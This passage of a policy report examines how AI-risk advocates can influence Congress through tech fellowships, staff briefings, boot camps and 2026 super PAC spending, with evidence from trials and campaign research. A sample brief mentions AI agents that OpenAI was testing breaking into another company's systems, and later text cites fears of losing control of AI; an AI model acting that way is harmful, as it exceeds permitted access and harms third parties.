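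Fellows placed with the majority have a better chance of seeing a bill move, because the majority controls the agenda, but majorities change. In 2026, TechCongress had fellows with the Republican majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs and China committees, and with the Democratic minority staff of the Oversight and Judiciary committees. After the November election, the parties will switch places. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic chairs have promised investigations of AI companies. The chairs will need staff who can read technical records.

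The two fellows on minority staffs know the subject and the people who will soon be hiring. But if their terms last a year from January 2026, they will end just as the Democrats take over, so the committees will have to renew or hire them to benefit from their knowledge. A programme that places people with both parties loses less when control changes, and its fellows can also help with the negotiations needed to pass a bill in the Senate.

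The choice between a generalist and an AI specialist depends partly on the office's existing staff. A TechCongress fellow with Representative Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, covers science, space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education, which is close to an ordinary legislative assistant's portfolio. A fellow with that range quickly learns what the member cares about but has little time to check whether a threshold in an AI bill makes sense. A specialist can do that work but may not notice when a compromise would hurt the member with voters at home, so a specialist needs a generalist in the same office.

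Offices sometimes assign technologists to work other than their most technical bills. Trahan's office co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, but its 2026 fellow, a software developer, works on consumer protection and privacy, perhaps because the office needs more help there. The host office decides what a fellow works on, so a donor who funds one to improve AI legislation cannot count on the fellow working on it.

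A one-year term makes it easier to recruit people from industry, who can try Congress without abandoning their careers. Many House legislative assistants don't stay in the job much longer than that. But a fellow who arrives in the summer of 2027 and leaves the next summer will miss both the start of that Congress and the end, when leaders often settle large bills. Learning procedure and building personal trust also take longer than a year. Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues found a link between effective members and long-serving aides, which suggests that a second year, or a permanent job, may be worth considerably more than the first year alone.

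### The ethics rules

House rules generally forbid private organisations from paying for the House's official work. The ban dates from 1977, when a House commission called for a "wall" between official and private money, according to a 1990 letter in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). Free labour also counts as a private contribution.

Fellowships are an exception. They must be part of an established programme that mainly benefits the fellow's education rather than the office, and they must not give special interests an undue advantage. Members may choose their fellows, but neither they nor their staff may raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own office.

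According to the House Ethics Committee, an office should not assign a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's knowledge. The committee's manual gives the example of a scientist whom a drug company continues to pay while she works for the House Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept her services if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

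Fellows must follow the same conduct rules as House employees, including the limits on gifts. But the manual also says that the House cannot technically enforce its rules against people it does not employ, and therefore recommends that offices get fellows to agree to behave in a way that reflects well on the House. The member may be responsible for what a fellow does in the member's name.

The Senate has a similar test, but the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021). The committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) requires the supervisor of any fellow who works for more than four weeks on outside pay to report the source and amount of that pay at the start and again every quarter. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group,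 notes in *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* that the House has no equivalent disclosure rule.

POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found that neither chamber was enforcing its rules and that some fellows worked on issues directly related to the groups paying them.

It is hard to define what counts as a benefit to the sponsor. The manual's example is a clear case, because a drug company gains money from a favourable law. A foundation concerned about AI gains no money from a reporting requirement, but it may have funded fellows in the hope that such laws would pass. If offices treated progress towards a donor's policy goals as a benefit, they could hardly let an AI fellow work on AI policy. Counting only financial gain, however, would let a rich donor pay for much of the staff work on a favoured subject without breaking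 the rule. The manual mentions sponsors and others with whom the fellow is affiliated, but it does not specify whether that includes a sponsor's donors.

### The dispute over outside money

Horizon became the centre of this argument in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story as one of covert influence by an organisation with billionaire backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

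Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz ran with his wife. It is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. According to the Washington Examiner, Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave $11.8 million more in 2023. The 2023 grant is about 39% of the $30.1 million that Grantable counts. Horizon has also received millions through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy donors in the technology industry.

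The Examiner's own criticism, from 2025, focused on export controls. Many effective altruists support limits on chip sales to China, and Horizon's website profiled two fellows who had worked on such limits, one supporting export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other studying them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

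Horizon replied that it does not take or promote policy positions, that its fellows and donors come from across the political spectrum, and that the host organisation directs all of a fellow's work. It has also said that it does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. Some evidence supports these claims. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed more fellows with Republicans than with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays opposing apocalyptic arguments about AI and burdensome regulation of it.

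Stretton's description doesn't fit the export-control examples well. Tighter controls would reduce Nvidia's sales, so it would be odd for "the AI industry" to want them, and national security hawks in both parties supported them for their own reasons. A House committee that favours export controls may simply have given its fellow the work it needed done.

But Horizon's reply doesn't address the influence that donors have without instructing anyone. By paying for experts in AI and biotechnology, donors make it cheaper for Congress to work on those subjects than on, say, housing. A full-time fellow is a large subsidy of the kind Hall and Deardorff described. Applicants may also share some of the donors' concerns, even if Horizon never asks about them. A member could hire a fellow freely, direct all the fellow's work and still get an adviser who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than most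 specialists do.

Choosing another programme does not entirely avoid Horizon's money. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page of grant data, lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS. Fellows' previous jobs are another possible source of bias. According to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, several of that year's fellows had worked for Meta, Google or a Microsoft subsidiary. Their inside knowledge is much of the reason to want them, but they may have kept some of their former employers' assumptions.

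Secrecy is the easiest part of the problem to fix. Tax filings reveal many grants only after a delay, and House offices do not have to disclose who pays a fellow. The House could copy the Senate's reporting rule and publish the reports. An office can also ask the programme who its main donors are before accepting a fellow, and have a permanent aide check the fellow's advice on any bill those donors publicly support.

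### Hiring specialists directly

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute broadly supports privately funded fellowships, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". A directly hired specialist has no sponsor to benefit, must follow rules the House can enforce, and can stay as long as the member wants.

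The main obstacle to hiring experts directly in the House is each office's budget. The House's pay ceiling would let an office match the base salary of most Horizon fellows, but at 2025 pay levels, a $130,000 salary would also cover about 1.6 legislative assistants, who together could handle a dozen subjects. A permanent specialist also takes one of the office's few permanent positions. Leading AI companies can offer salaries and shares that Congress cannot match, so direct hiring depends on finding people who want public service enough to accept less. Britain made hiring easier at its AI Security Institute by exempting it from the usual limits on civil service pay.

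Representative Moran's plan for the Congress that begins in January 2027 is an early test of this approach. His office wants to add someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security to work only on AI, alongside the legislative aide who already handles it. A specialist in his own office would give Moran advice he could not count on from committee staff, because he sits on none of the main committees for AI bills and will soon be in the minority. The specialist would also have plenty of work, since Irwin reports that Moran co-sponsored three export-control bills as well as his two AI safety bills.

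Moran calls the post a fellowship, but Irwin does not say who will pay for it. If Moran's office pays for it from its allowance, the new adviser will be an ordinary House employee despite the title. If an outside programme pays, the House's rules on fellows will apply, and neither Moran nor his staff may raise the money. Irwin reports that other House offices are expected to create similar posts, and they will also have to choose between giving up other staff and accepting a sponsor.

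## Briefing and training the staff already there

Most House offices will have neither a fellow nor an AI specialist when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The aide who covers technology will have to learn about AI from briefings, written summaries and short courses. Researchers have tested this kind of help in randomised trials, though the main trials covered subjects other than AI.

### A randomised trial in Congress

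The best evidence comes from Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*. In 2019 they randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to receive either help from researchers who specialised in the issues the office was working on or only research material that was already public. Random assignment should have spread the most ambitious members fairly evenly between the two groups.

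A trained go-between first met an office's aides and asked what the member wanted to do about child and family policy, the subject of the trial, and what evidence would be useful. The team then found researchers who knew that topic, taught them how Congress works, trained them not to lobby and set up meetings. Aides could ask for a fact sheet, a witness or comments on a bill's text.

This kind of help takes a modest amount of expert time. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests. About 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours responding, or less than four hours per request, not counting the go-betweens' work.

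In the six months after the help began, the 96 offices introduced 2,029 bills and resolutions. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those used research language, such as by citing a study or ordering one. The share of offices that introduced at least one child and family bill with research language was 23% higher in the group that got help. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind, so the help seems to have affected what the bills contained, not whether offices wrote them. Aides in the group that got help also rated research 7% higher as a way of understanding issues.

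The 23% figure could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. About 65% of the offices overall introduced a bill with research language. If the groups were equal in size, a relative increase of 23% would mean rates of about 72% and 58%, a difference of about six offices. A difference of 23 percentage points would mean rates of about 77% and 54%, or eleven offices. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article by two of the researchers in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the difference statistically significant. That fits the larger gap better, since a gap of six offices could easily arise by chance. Either way, the result depends on what a few offices did in half a year.

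The survey result is weaker. Crowley and colleagues asked aides how much they valued three uses of research: understanding an issue, deciding on a policy, and defending or attacking a proposal. Only the first showed a difference, with a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With three independent tests, the chance that at least one will fall below that threshold by luck is about 14%. Aides who had just received free help may also have answered favorably out of politeness.

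### What the trial can say about AI

Research language is a poor measure of a bill's quality. The coders gave credit for citing evidence or calling for a study, but did not judge whether the evidence was sound or supported the bill. A bill that required developers to report AI accidents within 72 hours would do more than one that ordered a two-year study of them, but it might not count as using research, while the study bill would.

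Issues in Science and Technology argues that references to scientific evidence help bills succeed. It cites a review of 30 years of behavioural health bills, in which those with such references were over three times as likely to become law. But sponsors who expect a bill to pass probably take more care over its text, so the references may be a sign of serious intent and have little effect of their own.

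A larger obstacle to applying the trial to AI risk is that its go-betweens asked what the office wanted and then found someone who could help. Advocates worried about AI usually arrive with a problem the office has not considered and a law they would like, and the trial did not test that kind of visit. The trial also drew on a field with decades of research into which programmes work, while experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

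The trial is therefore good evidence for having someone neutral answer whatever questions an aide has, a service that few AI organisations offer. Aides seem to want this kind of help. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that aides keep coming to him for help because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction. Briefings sponsored by AI companies often meet this need.

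### Research by email

Emailing legislators is much simpler than matching researchers to offices. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*. They randomly selected three-quarters of 4,050 state legislators on health committees and, between March 2020 and March 2021, sent them and any staff up to 75 emails. Each email went out under a researcher's name, linked to a fact sheet of a page or two on an issue the pandemic had made urgent, and included an offer to answer questions. The other quarter got no emails.

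The team then counted the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 that contained any of about 200 research phrases, such as "data shows". Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more of these posts, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 48%. The absolute difference was small, with an average of 1.59 posts over 16 months in the emailed group and 1.36 in the other. About 70% of all the legislators wrote none. The researchers estimate that the emails produced 789 extra posts, or roughly one for every 290 emails if every legislator in the emailed group received all 75.

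Legislators who received the emails also posted much less about the need for new research, an effect that seems to have been unintended. The paper reports a 69% drop in its results but 31% in its abstract, apparently because someone misread a ratio of 0.31 as a 31% drop. The researchers suggest these legislators may have felt that enough research already existed.

This trial had a far larger sample than the one in Congress and did not rely on legislators' self-reports. But posts are less directly tied to lawmaking than bills are, and the team could not check whether the posts were accurate. The replies may have mattered more than the posts, since each mailing led on average to two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify.

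Scott and colleagues also mention an experiment in which legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it, a result closer to what most advocates want. An advocate's briefing might have less effect, because the listener has more reason to distrust it.

### Briefings on AI risk

The evidence on AI risk briefings comes mostly from the people who gave them. One of the earliest accounts is *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Akash, 2023). Akash worked with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had done little policy work before. He practised with role-plays and lower-stakes meetings, sent a short email to a long list of technology aides, and held between 50 and 70 meetings in May and June 2023.

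Many of the aides asked Akash whether he had draft legislation. They wanted a short text they could edit or reject, rather than having to work out the solution to an unfamiliar problem themselves. He thought his main effect was to make aides think more about AI risk and give it higher priority. He also doubted he could have got so many meetings on another subject. ChatGPT was about six months old, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023) describes hundreds of private meetings on AI that summer. Aides were unusually willing to listen, but many other people were also talking to them.

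The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group founded in 2023, tried to keep such contacts going. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in 2025 that it held half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. By his count, a team averaging about six full-time staff held 406 meetings in just under two years. That is a little over 50 a quarter for a Congress with 535 members, so "most of the people" must mean a fairly small group of aides, even if the pace had risen by 2025.

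The most concrete result Green-Lowe reports is that three offices accepted the group's edits to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. None of the bills passed. He would not name the offices, to protect their confidence, so outsiders cannot check the edits. He was also appealing for money to keep the group open, which gave him a reason to present its record well.

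He acknowledged that the group lacked influence on Congress's official thinking. Two congressional reports on AI from those years mentioned "existential" risk and "alignment" only in footnotes that dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. He wrote that some members and many aides had pushed for a fuller assessment, but that the final reports did not reflect their views.

Later campaigns reached more offices with a more radical message. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. It had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). It has also helped people send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. These numbers measure effort, not what offices did differently afterwards.

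Congress became more worried about AI during this period. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April at which one member after another expressed fears about AI. But AI was also improving quickly, and voters were using it every day. LaCasse links that autumn's proposals to fears about losing control of AI after the summer's cyber incidents. Briefings may have helped members interpret these events, but nobody can say how much without a comparison group.

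### Running a useful meeting

Practitioners agree fairly well on how to run a meeting, though no trial has compared their methods. Suppose that in January 2027 an advocate wants co-sponsors for a new version of Representative Moran's incident-reporting bill.

The advocate first has to choose an office. Moran will be in the minority, so a Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which received his 2026 bill, would be a good choice, especially one who has already worked on AI. The first meeting should be with the legislative assistant who covers technology. Campaigns often make the mistake of counting meetings, which rewards booking the easiest ones. Green-Lowe concedes that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, since refusing would be more awkward than listening.

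The next step is a one-page brief. Akash began carrying one halfway through his series of meetings and wished he had started sooner. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* offers a four-page document to leave with the office and a one-page cheat sheet for the visitor. An aide with six other subjects may never read four pages, so the first page has to make sense on its own. No single format is best. The systematic review *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* describes a test of four styles of brief on state policymakers, who found all four clear and credible, but which one they found useful depended partly on their job.

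A brief for the reporting bill might read:

> **Request:** Will the Representative join the AI incident-reporting bill as an original co-sponsor in January?
>
> **Problem:** In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. No federal law makes developers report such incidents to the government.
>
> **What the bill does:** It gives developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department.
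>
> **Objections:** Developers may already have to report some incidents to California. Some critics will want the reports to be public.

The usual mistake in a brief is trying to explain everything about AI. Another is leaving out objections to the proposal. Green-Lowe says one of the questions he heard most often was what some other group thought of his proposal, because offices prefer bills that can pass. An aide who first hears an objection from an opponent has less reason to trust the next brief.

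The request in a briefing has to be something the member can do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes a British parliamentarian who stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now raises the next step earlier. "Take AI risk seriously" is a weak request because an office can agree to it without doing anything. A request to co-sponsor a bill, ask a question at a hearing or send a letter to an agency is stronger because the office either does it or doesn't.

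Practitioners disagree about how much to ask for. Green-Lowe found that talking about banning superintelligence drew blank stares and quickly ended the meeting, while proposing mandatory audits led to invitations to return. García Martínez, who works for ControlAI, had the opposite experience in Britain. Staff and members told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts 125 parliamentarians who had signed by May 2026.

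Two differences help reconcile these experiences. The British statement called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems and did not mention a ban, and parliamentarians were willing to sign an alarming description of the problem when the remedy was fairly ordinary. Most of García Martínez's first briefings were also with politicians, who can decide on the spot, and only 14 of 140 were with staff alone. In Congress, an advocate could reasonably describe the full risk and still ask for a reporting bill. Hiding the larger concern would be a mistake, since aides in different offices compare notes.

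If the aide is interested, the advocate should have text ready. A paragraph the office can add to an existing bill is often more useful than a complete model bill, because the aide can show it to a legislative director the same day. The three edits Green-Lowe reports were of this kind. The office may, however, keep the easy parts and drop the one that matters. García Martínez advises deciding beforehand which parts of a proposal are essential and compromising on the rest. For a reporting bill, the definition of an incident is probably essential, but the choice between a seven-day and a ten-day deadline is not. An organisation also needs to know its legal position before it offers text, because US charities may lobby only within limits.

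The last step is following up, which is where polite interest most often passes for commitment. Aides spend much of their week listening to people who want something, and they are good at sounding encouraging. The advocate can learn more from what the office spends on the request:

| What happens after the meeting | What it costs the office | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| The aide thanks the advocate and asks to stay in touch | Nothing | Courtesy |
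| The aide asks where the committee or other groups stand | A little time | Interest, with doubts about the politics |
| The aide brings in the legislative director or sends back edits | Staff time | The office is considering it |
| The member co-sponsors the bill | Some political risk | Public support, though not a promise to vote for it |

An office can stop at any row for reasons unrelated to the briefing. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, people who worked with the state's legislature said that political considerations, including the effect on a member's district and who opposed the bill, often outweighed research, especially on controversial issues. An aide may accept everything in a brief and still advise the member to avoid the issue.

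In a useful follow-up, the advocate answers the aide's questions within a day or two and asks when the office will decide. If the office says no, the advocate should ask why, because "the chair opposes it" and "we don't think it would work" call for different responses. The advocate also has to keep coming back, because legislative assistants change jobs so often that the person who understood the brief in January may have left by the time the committee votes. One purpose of quarterly meetings is to find out who has replaced whom.

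### Boot camps

A course can cover far more than a half-hour meeting. The best-known course for congressional staff is the three-day boot camp at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Twenty-eight aides attended in August 2023, according to Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023). They included staff for Representative Ted Lieu, Senator Rick Scott, and committees that deal with commerce, foreign affairs and China.

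Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 sessions for that August, on subjects including data, chips, health care, schools, energy, national security, the law and AI agents. Judging by the titles, one was mainly about making AI safe. That breadth suits a legislative assistant who handles AI in every policy area, but an hour on safety is too little to prepare anyone to judge a bill on frontier models. The aide would leave with a better idea of what to ask and the names of several professors to call, which may be the most valuable thing the course provides.

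Staff also hear from people with a stake in the rules. One of the 2026 dinners featured Nvidia's Jensen Huang, four months before his Senate testimony. The closing conversation included John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company. Stanford has a stake too, and the organisers used their welcome letter to argue for sustained investment in academic research. The Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Aides can learn a lot from these speakers but should check their claims.

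It is hard to tell how much difference a boot camp makes. Attendance shows demand and satisfaction surveys show whether attendees enjoyed it, but neither measures its effect. What their offices did next is not much better evidence, because interested offices are the most likely to send someone. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after his aide went to Stanford, but he had introduced his ChatGPT-written resolution months before the aide went.

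A better evaluation would be fairly cheap. If more aides applied than the course could take, the organisers could choose among qualified applicants by lottery. Six months later, they could give everyone who had applied the same short AI bill with several drafting faults, such as a threshold that misses the models it is meant to cover, and see who found them. That would test a skill aides need at work, which neither the trial in Congress nor the study of emailed summaries measured. The follow-up would also show how many of the trained aides still worked in Congress.

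## Electing members sympathetic to action on AI risk

Only members of Congress can introduce bills, offer amendments, question witnesses at a hearing and vote, however well their aides understand an AI bill. Members can also bargain by offering their votes in return for changes to other members' bills. Senators have more bargaining power than representatives because most routine Senate business needs unanimous consent, and one senator who objects can delay a bill for days.

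A member also sets the office's priorities and hires its staff. Representative Moran, for example, could look for someone to work only on AI without a committee's approval. Electing a member who cares about AI risk can therefore create jobs for experts whom another office would turn away. Changing the member probably also affects the politics of an office's bills more than changing the staff would, since Kao and Ji found that members account for most of the left–right differences between offices.

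A new representative has only one vote in 435. The House passed its 2025 budget bill, which included a moratorium on state AI laws, by a single vote, but few votes are that close. A new member is more likely to matter as a sponsor or negotiator, and doing either well takes skill and a good committee seat as well as sympathy.

### The money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, both backed largely by people in the technology industry, fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together.

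Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the group $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
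| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 or 42 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The totals and win counts come from NDTV Profit, which got its figure for Public First's spending from the group itself. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that point, including the Mississippi Senate race, where it backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. A week after the vote, Republicans had secured 44 Senate seats without Mississippi, according to The New Arab's *A week after US midterms, progressives are still celebrating historic wins* (2026). They finished with a net loss of nine, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026), which leaves them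 with the same 44 seats, so Hyde-Smith must have lost.

Sataua cites a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, spread across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own figures are probably higher because they include state races, overhead and money passed to other groups. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida.

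Most of the money went to primaries, where the two networks spent $50.7 million by Sledge's count, mainly in competitive races. By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

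Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that supports data centres spent $4.8 million on Republican senator Darline Graham's campaign. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a heavily Republican state.

### Alex Bores in New York

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary decides who represents it. Bores, a state assemblyman who had worked in the software industry, ran there as a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Outside groups spent more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle. On June 23 he finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote, according to Fortune (2026).

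Leading the Future had helped defeat Bores, one of the best-known legislators to write an AI law, but its money may not have caused the defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network attacked him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he argued that the backlash took Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. That is possible, but Fortune counted $19 million of support for Bores from groups that favour AI safety, and a little-known candidate often gains as voters learn who is running.

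The network did not get an ally in the seat either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes, and on election night he told both AI companies that he would not take direction from them. Bores and Lasher might well have voted the same way on most AI bills, so Public First's $15 million could have bought a more expert sponsor and negotiator, and perhaps encouraged other state legislators, but it probably would not have added a vote for regulation.

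Leading the Future later lost donor support because of the fight. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Sledge suggests that this one primary may have led the industry to keep a lower profile in the autumn, though public anger about data centres gave it another reason.

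### Scott Wiener in California

Wiener, a state senator, wrote SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The top two candidates in a California primary advance to the November election regardless of party, and in San Francisco both were Democrats. Wiener's opponent, Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, had the support of labour and Nancy Pelosi, who was retiring from the seat. Chan conceded the day after the election. Wiener led 55% to 44% at that point, with about 57% of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

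Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The money may have helped, but Wiener was already one of California's best-known legislators, and his campaign was about much more than AI. In his victory statement, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), he promised to work on housing, health care, clean energy and transport, and mentioned AI only as one thing that people rather than corporations should decide.

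A Democrat was certain to win the seat, so the result did not affect the balance between the parties. But the House gains a member who has twice taken an AI safety bill through both houses of a legislature, which few members of Congress have done even once. The legislature passed Wiener's first frontier AI bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Wiener returned the next year with a narrower bill, which the governor signed.

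### Manny Rutinel in Colorado

Of the three races, only Rutinel's changed which party held the seat. The Republican representative for Colorado's 8th District, Gabe Evans, had won it by less than a percentage point in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rutinel, a Democratic state legislator, made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign.

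Rutinel had help from two groups that favour regulation. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen but focused mainly on AI regulation, had spent $977,000 supporting him in his primary.

The simplest explanation for Rutinel's win in November is the national swing to the Democrats. Within a week of the election, they had taken 45 House seats from Republicans, many in districts far safer for Republicans than Evans's. In The New Republic's *Transcript*, the political scientist Jake Grumbach says that each party's candidates now rise and fall together in wave elections. Democrats also did not need this seat for their majority, since they won at least 260 seats and needed only 218.

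Rutinel may not put catastrophic risk first. The Colorado law he helped write in 2024 deals mainly with discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. His support for that law does not guarantee that he would support regulating frontier developers, so someone who wants Congress to do so would have to ask him.

### Why a win count does not measure the effect of money

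Leading the Future's candidates won at least 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. A network can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway, so the gap doesn't show that Leading the Future is better at elections. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive races.

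A better measure would compare a network's wins with the number its candidates could have expected without its help. Suppose that 40 of a network's 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance:

expected wins without the money = (40 × 0.95) + (8 × 0.5) = 42

These odds are invented, but they show that a record like Leading the Future's is possible even if the money changed nothing.

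The comparison is also unfair to a network that backs the wrong party in a wave year. By the summer Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Its final win rate was lower partly because it backed Republicans who lost in November. It spent more than $850,000 on one of them, Scott Singer in Florida, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. The national mood probably affected that result more than either network did.

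Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Donalds supported state AI regulation that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI. Donors may still get a meeting for their money, but a politician who won for many other reasons has little need to adopt their policy.

However, counting wins misses any effect on members the networks never attacked. White argues that Fairshake had power in Congress largely because lawmakers feared it, and that its losses have reduced that fear. A similar fear of AI money would mainly help opponents of regulation, since passing a law takes many more votes than blocking one. Members can also fear voters. In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of respondents said AI would do society more harm than good.

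### What research on campaigns has found

Researchers need races that differ in spending but in little else to isolate the effect of money. Steven Levitt (1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so each candidate's appeal stayed roughly the same. He found that spending an extra $100,000 in 1990 prices, or about $250,000 now, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

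On that estimate, the $600,000 that Public First spent against Evans would have shifted the result by less than one point. The same rate cannot hold for very large sums, because the thirtieth leaflet a voter receives has much less effect than the first. If it did hold, $15 million would have been worth up to 20 points to Bores.

Field experiments give an even lower figure for general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 of them, in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. Most of the experiments involved mail, phone calls or visits, so they are weaker evidence about television and online ads.

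Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people and found that an ad changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points on average. They measured this soon after people had seen the ad, and such effects can fade quickly. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) persuaded then Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to choose at random where and when it first ran television ads. The heaviest advertising raised his support by about five points, but most of the gain had disappeared a week later.

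Campaign spending probably has more effect in primaries than in general elections. Primary voters cannot choose by party, and many know little about the candidates, so new information is more likely to change their minds. Kalla and Broockman found that contact could persuade voters in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, though from far fewer experiments. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) studied elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that television ads had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. That fits the same explanation, although they studied general elections.

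This evidence supports the networks' decision to spend early. A two-point shift could decide a primary as close as Bores's, though it wouldn't change the result in a seat the candidate wins by 30. Rival campaigns also cancel each other out to some extent. If the two networks' ads had been equally persuasive, only the $7 million difference in their spending would have helped Bores.

### Whether expert candidates become effective members

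First-term members start with little influence. Estimates by Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues imply that they averaged about 0.6 on the Legislative Effectiveness Score, while committee chairs averaged nearly 5. Someone who helps elect a newcomer is therefore investing partly in what that member might do several terms later.

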